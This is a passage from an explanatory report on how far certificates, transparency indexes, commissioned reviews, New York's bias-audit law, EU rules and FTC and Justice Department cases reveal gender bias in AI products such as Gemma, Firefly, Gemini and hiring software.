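An outside test is more convincing if other people can repeat it. Google can't alter a copy of Gemma that someone has already downloaded, so anyone with a copy can repeat Rickman's test on the same model years later. Imagen and Firefly, however, run on their makers' computers, and the companies can change or withdraw them at any time. Contreras has kept most of the 75 prompts private so that developers can't tune their models to them before future rounds of the test, but this makes the present results harder for others to check.

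Test results are also hard to explain. Contreras thinks Nova Canvas is more balanced because of choices Amazon made, most likely a layer that rewrites prompts or filters pictures, but more balanced training data could have produced the same pictures. The cause affects whether the balance will last, because a rewriting layer may fail on an unusual prompt or apply its correction where it does not belong, as happened with Gemini's historical pictures in 2024.

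Outsiders also cannot infer from a product what checks its maker carried out. Gemma's treatment of women's care needs is consistent with Google never having tested summaries for gender bias, having tested them with a method that missed the problem, or having found the problem and judged it small enough to accept. These would be very different failures of an ethical AI programme, and outsiders would need internal records to tell which one occurred. Similarly, Llama 3's even-handed summaries do not show that Meta tested for gender bias in care records.

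A business customer may also be using a product quite different from the ones the researchers tested. Contreras used the generators through their developer interfaces and relaxed the safety filters where the companies allowed it. Stricter filters could change the mix of pictures by blocking some requests. One of Amazon's other generators refused 9 of the 75 prompts, mostly those about people in authority. A council that buys a tool for summarising care records gets a model with the supplier's instructions and perhaps extra training, any of which could shrink or widen the gender gap.

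A measured error rate can depend heavily on whether the test counts the software's less confident answers. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test on its updated software and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women. The outside retest in August 2018 found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, while the outside researchers had counted every answer. A customer who discarded the less confident answers might have seen something like IBM's figure, but would otherwise have seen an error rate about five times as high.

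## What certificates, disclosure scores and company-paid reviews show

Companies can also cite outside assessments, such as certificates for how they manage AI, scores for openness, and reports by reviewers they have hired. These can be good evidence that a company follows a procedure or publishes what it knows, but they are usually weak evidence about gender bias, because few assessors measured how a product depicts or treats women and men.

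### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI. To earn a certificate under it, a company must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities and assess the risks of its AI systems, including their possible effects on individuals, groups and society. It must then carry out its plans, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct any faults. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and documentation, and the company must justify leaving any out.

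The certifier usually audits in two stages. It first reads the company's documents to see whether the management system is ready, then checks whether staff follow it by interviewing them and sampling records. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter checks in between. These audits can expose failures. For example, if a company's procedure requires a bias test before every release and the auditor finds a release without one, the company has to correct the problem.

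The standard sets no limit on gender bias. It lists fairness as an objective a company might adopt, but the company chooses the measure, the baseline and the pass mark. A company whose image generator almost never drew a woman as a doctor could still earn the certificate if it had assessed the risk, recorded its decisions and followed its own plans.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, cites the ISO/IEC 42001 standard as a reference for six aspects of responsible AI, including security, safety and accountability, but not for fairness. In a survey of business leaders included in the report, 36% said the standard had influenced their responsible AI practices, a much looser connection than certification. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year, but the share that rated their own response to AI incidents as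 "excellent" also fell, from 28% to 18%.

Every certificate applies only to the products and activities in its scope. Google lists certificates for the Gemini app, Google Cloud and its office software, Google Workspace. The list does not include Gemma, the downloadable model that played down women's care needs in Rickman's test. A council that runs Gemma on its own computers therefore can't rely on the Gemini app's certificate.

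Even within its scope, the certificate covers how Google manages a product. Google had already announced the Gemini app's certificate when Beldagli and colleagues found one woman among Gemini's 100 pictures of intensive care fellows. The certificate and the finding can both be sound, because the standard does not require any particular mix of men and women in generated pictures.

Google also reports a "mature" rating for Google Cloud AI from Coalfire, a cybersecurity and compliance firm that evaluated Google Cloud's readiness to meet ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US government guide. A readiness rating describes how well a company has prepared its governance. It could help a business customer judge whether Google has people and procedures for handling complaints about bias, but not how often Google's products give biased results.

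It is unclear whether Adobe holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifications it explains to customers mainly concern security and privacy, and success in those areas does not ensure fairness. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), who trained image classifiers on four sets of facial data. Adding noise during training protected the privacy of the people in the data but also made the classifiers less fair and less accurate.

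### The White House commitments and their scores

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies. Google signed in July and Adobe in September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Google met 23 indicators (76.7%), Adobe met 11 (36.7%), and the average was 53.3%.

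These scores do not show that Google did more than Adobe about bias. The seventh commitment's title promises research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination", but its four indicators are about trust and safety teams, AI safety research, privacy and children. Google met all four and Adobe met one.

| Commitment | Indicator | How bias enters the scoring | Google | Adobe |
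|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on societal risks | Empower trust and safety teams | As an example of a risk the team should address | Met | Not met |
| Research on societal risks | Advance AI safety research | Not mentioned | Met | Not met |
| Research on societal risks | Advance privacy | Not mentioned | Met | Not met |
| Research on societal risks | Protect children | Not mentioned | Met | Met |
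| Red-teaming | Cover every listed risk | As an example within one of five areas | Not met | Not met |
| Public reporting | Report on societal risks | As an example of a societal risk | Met | Not met |

The seventh commitment has bias in its title, but Adobe earned its one point there for its policy against child sexual abuse material, which includes tools that detect and block known images. Wang and colleagues knew that Adobe had published research on AI fairness but did not count it as AI safety research, so Adobe's work on bias earned no points under this commitment.

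The fault lies mainly with the commitment. The researchers took their indicators word for word from the White House text, which mentions bias in the title but not in the sentence on what companies will do. The researchers themselves criticise that sentence as too vague to judge consistently.

The two indicators from other commitments are more relevant, but they don't isolate gender bias either. Google met the one on societal risks because its technical report on Gemini included evaluations of them. Adobe missed it because the researchers found nothing specific beyond concern about deepfakes. Google missed the red-teaming indicator because its tests did not cover what can happen when a model uses other software tools, which means a company could test thoroughly for gender bias and still score zero on that indicator.

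A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may still have acted on the commitment, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. For example, the researchers accepted that Adobe's staff had red-teamed Firefly, but gave Adobe a zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the exercises covered. They also knew that Adobe had an AI ethics engineering team, but found no clear evidence that its trust and safety staff had enough authority or resources.

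The search could also have missed documents. The researchers looked through company publications by hand and used an AI search tool to find more, but they note that companies often remove pages or bury them deep in their websites. The scores also depended on judgement. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion.

A company can also score points without taking action. Anthropic and Cohere received full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because their main models produce neither. Adobe earned its four labelling points with a working system, but they make up more than a third of its total and do not measure stereotyping. The scores are also for Firefly Image 3 and Gemini 1.0, which the companies have since replaced.

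### What developers disclose about risks and outside evaluations

The questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index are more detailed. It scores developers of foundation models, the large AI models that many products depend on, by how much they disclose. A company can earn a point by publishing a bad result, so a high score indicates openness rather than fairness.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the average was about 41. Google also scored 41, for Gemini 2.5. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14. Stanford HAI's report reprints these scores, so it does not independently confirm them.

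Adobe declined to take part in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The project's summary page reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers used public information to score six other companies that did not cooperate, but they did not do this for Adobe, so it has no score rather than a score of zero.

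The results for individual indicators are more useful here than the totals.

| What the developer disclosed | Developers, out of 13 | Google among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Results of tests of what the model can do | 12 | Yes |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 | No |
| Names of outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 | No |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 | No |
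| Code and prompts that let others repeat its risk tests | 1 (IBM) | No |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the first two rows differ because good results on capability tests help a company sell its model, while published risks could expose it to lawsuits. This would apply to gender bias too, because a company that publishes a table showing men in nine of every ten pictures of doctors gives its critics a number to quote.

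Even the four developers that published risk results may have reported nothing about gender. None of the 100 indicators is about bias alone. Earlier editions had separate questions on unintentional harms, with bias as an example, and on malicious uses such as disinformation. The 2025 edition merged them into one set of questions about risk. A developer could probably earn the point for risk tests by publishing results on cyberattacks and weapons, without reporting how its model treats women.

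The index counts outside evaluators in the same general way. A named evaluator may have examined only severe risks, as those in Google's 2026 report did.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but this may not mean that companies disclosed less, because the researchers replaced or rewrote most of the indicators and made several harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same. Google's score fell by six points, which could reflect harder indicators as easily as greater secrecy.

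Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. Developers could send corrections and further information after seeing their provisional scores, and this raised the final scores by almost ten points on average. Google was one of seven companies that prepared their own reports. Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. A colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

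Stanford HAI checked whether the developers of seven leading models from 2025, all now superseded, had reported results on particular public tests. The models included Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Almost all the developers reported results on the same few tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. Results were sparse on nine tests of safety and responsibility, including BBQ, the bias test that Google has also run on Gemma. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of the nine.

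Stanford HAI says that developers may test for these problems internally. Without shared results, however, customers cannot compare models or see whether a new version has improved. Part of the difficulty is technical, because a fairness measure that suits hiring software may be wrong for medical diagnosis. Developers could still report results on a shared test such as BBQ, as well as on tests suited to particular uses.

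Outsiders can run BBQ themselves, and Stanford's HELM Safety project includes it in a set of five tests. Most recent models average between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 across the set, but that average combines bias with other subjects, such as whether a model helps users harm themselves or others. If the five tests counted equally, a model could score 1.00 on four of them and 0.70 on BBQ and still average 0.94. A company could advertise the 0.94 without mentioning that bias was the model's weakest result.

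### Reviews that companies commission

A commissioned review can be much more thorough than a transparency score, because the company can give the reviewer access to internal records and data. In 2023 Google published a civil rights audit by WilmerHale, an American law firm it had hired. Lawyers are well qualified to judge whether a company has serious policies against discrimination. Finding out whether Google's models describe men and women differently would also require tests like the ones Rickman ran on the care records.

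The audit reviewed Google's earlier policies, so it can't show how well the present ones work. Google published it before Gemini's failure with historical pictures in 2024 and before the 2025 revision that removed gender from the wording of its AI Principles.

The HireVue and pymetrics reviews led to different disputes. Critics of HireVue objected that the company had claimed more in its press release than its reviewer, ORCAA, had checked. ORCAA's conclusions could be accurate and still not support the press release. To show that HireVue's predictions work equally well for men and women, a reviewer would need to compare the predictions for each group with later outcomes, such as how well the people hired did their jobs.

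With pymetrics, critics were more concerned that the auditors had agreed to test whether the company complied with the four-fifths rule. That standard is limited because software can select men and women at similar rates and still be poor at identifying which women would do the job well. Passing the test therefore does not show that the software is fair in every way an applicant might care about.

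Readers can judge a quotation from either review by asking what result would have changed the reviewer's conclusion. If pymetrics' process had produced models with an impact ratio of 0.6 for women, the Northeastern team's tests should have revealed it. If HireVue's software had produced the same ratio, ORCAA might have heard about it in an interview, but ORCAA did not analyse the data that would have shown it. Both companies paid for their reviews, but the pymetrics review is much stronger evidence about selection rates.

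### Shareholder requests to Alphabet

In 2024 some shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, proposed an independent human rights impact assessment of Google's AI-driven targeted advertising. Such an assessment could examine whether women see fewer adverts for well-paid jobs than men with similar browsing histories. The proposal failed after the board recommended voting against it, arguing that the company's policies and oversight already addressed the issue.

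The result is a poor guide to what most investors wanted. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about 51% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If they oppose a proposal, it fails even if every other shareholder supports it. A proposal that won 20% of all votes despite their opposition would have the support of about 41% of the votes they do not control.

Even if the shareholder proposal passed, it would not necessarily produce an independent audit. If Alphabet chose and paid the assessor, set the questions and decided what to publish, the result would be another commissioned review. Shareholders who want an independent audit would have to specify in the proposal who appoints the assessor, what data the assessor can see and who controls publication.

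## Bias audits required by law

A company that commissions a voluntary review can choose what the reviewer tests and whether the public sees the result. New York City limited that choice in July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The law covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. European Union law also requires audits of the largest online platforms and bias checks on some high-risk AI, but neither requirement includes counting how many women appear in AI-generated images.

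### Who needs an audit in New York

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. This duty falls on the employer or agency, not the company that makes the software. The law applies to jobs based at least part time in a New York City office and to remote jobs attached to one.

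Software counts as such a tool only if it produces a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, and the employer either relies on that output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. An employer that rejects everyone who scores below 60 therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives the score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% does not.

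The rule probably doesn't cover a language model that only summarises CVs, because a summary is not a score or a ranking. A recruiter's software could understate women's experience, as Gemma understated women's care needs, without anyone having to audit it.

The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, must not work for the employer or the vendor, and must have no significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor picks the auditor and pays for the work. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. An "independent audit" under the law is therefore a commissioned audit with conflict-of-interest rules. The factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors, with poor results.

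### What the auditor calculates for women and men

If the software selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group it selects and then the impact ratio. In the city's worked example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) move forward. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the men's rate, or 0.98.

If the software gives scores instead, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates what share of each group scored above it. In the city's second example, 54.3% of the 92 men and 44.7% of the 76 women scored above the median, a ratio of 0.82.

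The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. The audit would not show this, because the calculation doesn't take into account where the employer sets the cut-off.

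The auditor must repeat the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. The combinations can reveal much larger gaps. In the city's second example, 25% of Asian women scored above the median, compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. (The example has only 12 Asian women, so one more high score would have raised their rate to 33%.)

Auditors can leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, although they must still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. This keeps tiny samples from producing alarming ratios, but it can also remove the only sign of possible bias. In the city's first example, an auditor could lawfully omit the only ratio below 0.8, which is for Native American women (17 of the 2,571 applicants).

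Before using the software, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, rate and impact ratio for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the law does not require the employer to provide one.

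The law sets no minimum passing ratio. The city's guidance says that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results", so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 for women and keep using the software. Laws against discrimination still apply, and the city refers discrimination complaints to its human rights commission. The council reasoned that publishing the results would reduce bias, because applicants could avoid biased employers and employers would want fairer software.

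The law also leaves much of the method to the auditor. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

### Few employers publish an audit

Publishing audits can work only if people can find them. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

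The employers without a published audit may not have broken the law. They may use no such software, may be waiting for an auditor, or may have posted the report where the students did not find it. They may also have decided that their software falls outside the definition, and the law gives outsiders no way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when nobody outside a company can tell whether it complied with the law or broke it.

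The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants. It also dates from the law's first five months. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, wider search that found little more. By November 2024, the researchers had located audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies.

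Employers have a reason to keep bad results private. The 13 different reports the Cornell team analysed contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall short of the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The fine for breaking the city's law is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

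The published audits therefore probably show less bias than the unpublished ones. The Cornell team could not prove this because nobody knows how many unpublished audits exist or what they found.

### How the city checked compliance

The city's own enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaints line never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

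The department had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted results. The department had not used its own written procedure for investigations or consulted the city's technology office.

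A low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers reach the wrong office. Applicants also rarely know that software has rejected them, let alone whether an employer gave the software's score more weight than an interview.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and more use of technical experts. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or to investigate fully all the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

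Enforcement may now be getting tougher. WilmerHale, the law firm that carried out Google's civil rights audit, told clients in November to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has a new commissioner, more money and more staff (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). The forecast is about the department's work in general and does not show that more employers are publishing bias audits.

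### What the published audits show about women

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. (This is compatible with the nine low ratios out of 386 in the Cornell study, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted if any of them is low.) All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing all women with all men.

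Gerchick and colleagues found so much missing information that the ratios, which look favorable on gender, are hard to rely on. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and in several, the people with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The rules forbid auditors to guess the missing information, so auditors leave these applicants out.

The researchers calculated how far the missing applicants could change each ratio. The lowest possible selection rate for women assumes that everyone with missing information was a woman whom the software rejected:

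Lowest possible rate = women selected ÷ (women who applied + applicants of unknown sex)

Suppose the software selects 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio is 1.00. If all 200 were women and the software rejected them, the true selection rate for women would be 250 ÷ 700, or 36%, and the ratio would be 0.71. If it selected them instead, the ratio would be 1.29.

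On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check across all groups might have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The second assumption is more plausible, although people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their sex or race.

Some audits contain no evidence about real applicants. If an employer has too little data from its own use of the software, the auditor can use "test data", and the city sets no standard for producing it. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to give women and men equal results, however biased the software is.

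Auditors and employers also described results more favourably than the law justifies. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic information was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor declared a failure. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that advertises a "passed" audit is relying on a standard that the auditor or vendor chose.

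A published audit may also contain little information about the employer that posted it. The city lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, even if those employers were hiring for different kinds of jobs. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that appeared to contain some results from the same analyses. An applicant to one of those companies could not tell how much of the data came from that company.

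### What pooling hid in the pymetrics data

The Stanford-led study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues showed that software can satisfy the four-fifths rule overall and still show adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten. By contrast, the software recommended 55.1% of women and 55.7% of men across all positions, and few individual positions had large gender gaps.

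| Group | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of positions with enough data | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 17 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| All men | 1 | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Black women | 56 | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 71 | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 57 | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| White women | 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
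| White men | 4 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The pooled figure was therefore not badly misleading for women as a whole. Adverse impact was more common against women than against men, but it was rare for both. The large disparities were between racial groups, and men and women of the same race had broadly similar results. Black women faced adverse impact in fewer positions than Black men did, but a larger share of their applications went to positions where they faced it.

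The study cannot show how well New York's audits work. Its data end in December 2022, before the city began to enforce the law, and 52% of applicants had no recorded gender. It also covers only one vendor, which tried to remove bias from each model before use, so other vendors' software may treat women worse. The study does test the method of averaging across jobs and employers, which the city's guidance permits. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position.

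If ratios were calculated separately for each position, a position with 40 applicants would give a very uncertain ratio, and an employer that tested hundreds of positions would find some low ratios by chance. To address this, the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their group, and used a stricter statistical test. A revised law could require the same.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the European Union

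The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, including Google Search and YouTube, to undergo an audit every year at their own expense. The company chooses the auditor, subject to rules on conflicts of interest, so this too is a commissioned audit.

The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks". These risks include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and harm related to gender-based violence. If a Google search for "chief executive" returned almost only pictures of men, for example, Google might have to consider under this duty whether its ranking system contributed to discrimination.

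But the Act sets no acceptable share of women in search results. An auditor can conclude that Google properly assessed the risk of discrimination without counting the women and men in image results. A favourable opinion on this duty therefore supports a claim about Google's process. To judge whether one of Google's audit reports also provides evidence about the search results themselves, a reader would need to check whether the auditor ran its own searches, compared the results by gender and stated a baseline.

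The Act does not apply to Firefly, which generates images rather than hosting or searching other people's. It can apply to Google's AI models where Google builds them into Search, but it would cover the separate Gemini app only if the app itself qualified as a very large service.

Another part of the Act may be more useful for measuring gender bias. It requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data, so people the company did not hire can study the risks. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider a similar right for research on hiring software, since few vendors share data as pymetrics did.

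### What the EU AI Act requires on bias

The EU AI Act's most direct rules on bias apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. Sex discrimination in hiring is unlawful in the EU, so the duty covers gender. Like New York's law, the Act sets no minimum impact ratio.

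These duties were due to start in August 2026. Changes to the Act in 2026 moved the date to December 2027 for hiring software and the other uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

Most developers of hiring software will not need an outside assessor. They can check their own systems against the Act's requirements and declare that they comply, though this internal review has legal consequences. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor if the developer has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in regulated products follows the approval rules for the product, which sometimes require an outside assessor.

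A general image generator is not on the high-risk list. Using Firefly to illustrate a job advert does not make it recruitment software, even if every engineer pictured is a man. The Act requires image generators to mark their output as made by AI, but that label contains no information about gender balance.

Firefly and Gemini can still come under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Developers must keep technical documents that cover, where relevant, how they detect bias in training data, and the Commission can request them. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks, which can include harm to fundamental rights.

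The Commission could therefore use its powers to examine gender bias, but those powers do not establish regular audits. The Commission decides whether to investigate, and the technical documents are not public. The public instead receives a summary of the training data, like the one Adobe published for Firefly, which did not report how many of the images showed women.

Promises about gender tend to be more explicit in documents with less legal force. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) compares international texts on AI and finds that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which is not binding, has a full set of policies on gender, including the removal of stereotypes from AI systems. The AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, mention gender once. Cupać names weak enforcement as one of the main gaps across these texts.

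### Colorado, Illinois and the coverage of each product

Colorado passed a broader law than New York's in 2024. In its original form, it required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring, lending and health care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including on the basis of sex. Organisations using the software also had to assess its impact every year, but they could do this themselves, so the law did not require an independent audit. Legislators later postponed its start to June 2026 to give themselves time to revise it, so the 2024 text may no longer describe employers' duties.

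From 2028, Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful AI models. These audits are unlikely to examine how a model describes women or which job applicants it favors, even though they sound closer to an independent check on Google than anything in New York's law. Laws on frontier developers are mainly about catastrophic harm, such as help with making weapons.

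The table shows how far each law's audits or checks reach gender bias in four kinds of product.

| Product | New York City's Local Law 144 | EU Digital Services Act | EU AI Act | Illinois audits from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | None | None | No regular audit; the Commission can request documents on bias in training data | Unlikely to apply |
| Gemini | Only if an employer uses it to score or rank applicants and gives the result enough weight | Only where Google builds it into a covered service such as Search | No regular audit; the Commission can request documents and evaluate the model | Likely to apply to Google, but unlikely to cover gender bias |
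| Google Search | None | Yearly audit of how Google handles risks, including discrimination; no required count by gender | No regular audit of gender balance in results | Unlikely to cover gender bias |
| Hiring software | Yearly impact ratios by sex, if the employer gives the output enough weight; no pass mark | None | Bias checks from December 2027, usually by the developer itself | Unlikely to apply |

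## Cases where public authorities checked a company's claims or conduct

Public authorities can investigate a company's claims or products even where no law requires a regular audit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, stopped a face recognition company from claiming without evidence in its advertising that its software was free of gender bias. The US Justice Department made Meta, the owner of Facebook, meet numerical limits on gender skew in housing adverts. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France later found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex. No authority appears to have made a similar finding about a Google or Adobe product.

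### IntelliVision's "zero gender or racial bias"

IntelliVision sells face recognition software that other companies build into products such as home security systems. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company claimed on its website from late 2018 to early 2024 that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" because it was trained on "millions of faces".

The FTC announced its case in December 2024. Some of its evidence came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's published tests of algorithms that IntelliVision had submitted in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had no testing to support its claim. The company had trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people, then generated several variants of each picture.

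In its complaint, the FTC did not state how far apart the error rates for men and women were. It didn't need to, because IntelliVision had claimed to have no bias at all. If the company had promised error rates within two percentage points of each other, the FTC would have had to show a gap of more than two points.

Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who became chairman in January 2025, explained his vote in a statement attached to the agency's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024). He wrote that bias can be defined in ways other than unequal error rates, such as by what the developers intended or how carefully they trained the system, and that the FTC was not choosing a definition. But because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, he argued, the company needed evidence that its system was unbiased in every sense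 a reasonable customer might understand, including having equal error rates for men and women.

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars it from misrepresenting how its face recognition performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones. The company may claim a lack of bias only if it already has competent and reliable testing to support the claim. It must also keep records of that testing, including the number and source of the images and any results that contradict the claim.

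The order imposes no fine and does not require IntelliVision to make its software less biased. The company can keep selling the same product as long as it stops making claims it can't support. The order lasts 20 years, and Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims* puts the civil penalty for a violation at up to $51,744.

The FTC finalized the order in January 2025 by a vote of 5 to 0. *FTC investigation into IntelliVision regarding alleged bias*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation, still listed the order as in force in June 2026.

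By then the FTC had withdrawn another AI order, issued in 2024 against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. When it withdrew that order in December 2025, the FTC considered it wrong to condemn a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". That reasoning does not obviously undermine the IntelliVision order, which concerns what the company told customers.

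### Why a promise to "seek to" reduce bias is harder to challenge

The FTC can treat an advertising claim as deceptive if it is false or misleading, or if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim. IntelliVision's claim could be challenged on both grounds, because test results could contradict it and the company could not produce a test that supported it.

Adobe promises only that it "seeks to mitigate bias", so skewed pictures alone would not prove the promise false. The FTC would need evidence that Adobe made no serious effort, and Adobe could cite in response its prompt tests, its changes to Firefly and the records of its review board.

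Some of the companies' other statements would be easier to investigate. Jennifer Mulveny's remark that every new Adobe AI tool "must go through" the review board is a factual claim that the board's records could disprove. Google's promise of testing and monitoring would be false if Google did neither. But the FTC would need internal documents to prove either case, whereas anyone could read IntelliVision's test results online.

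This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because publishing a precise figure for gender balance carries a legal risk that stating a general principle mostly avoids. Ferguson's reasoning limits the advantage of vagueness only for companies that make a firm claim without defining its key word.

### How Facebook could skew an advert's audience by sex

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advert, and Meta's software then chooses which of those people see it. The Justice Department alleged that the software used information about users, including their sex, to predict which adverts would be relevant to them. As a result, an advert could reach mostly men or mostly women even if the advertiser had not asked for that.

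The software makes these choices through an auction each time it has space for an advert. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competing adverts:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advert's quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click on an advert, and the software predicts that 3% of women and 2% of men will click. Leaving quality aside, the advert is worth $0.30 for a woman and $0.20 for a man. If a rival advert is worth $0.25 for everyone, the landlord wins every auction for women and loses every auction for men, so a small difference in predicted clicks means that only women see the advert.

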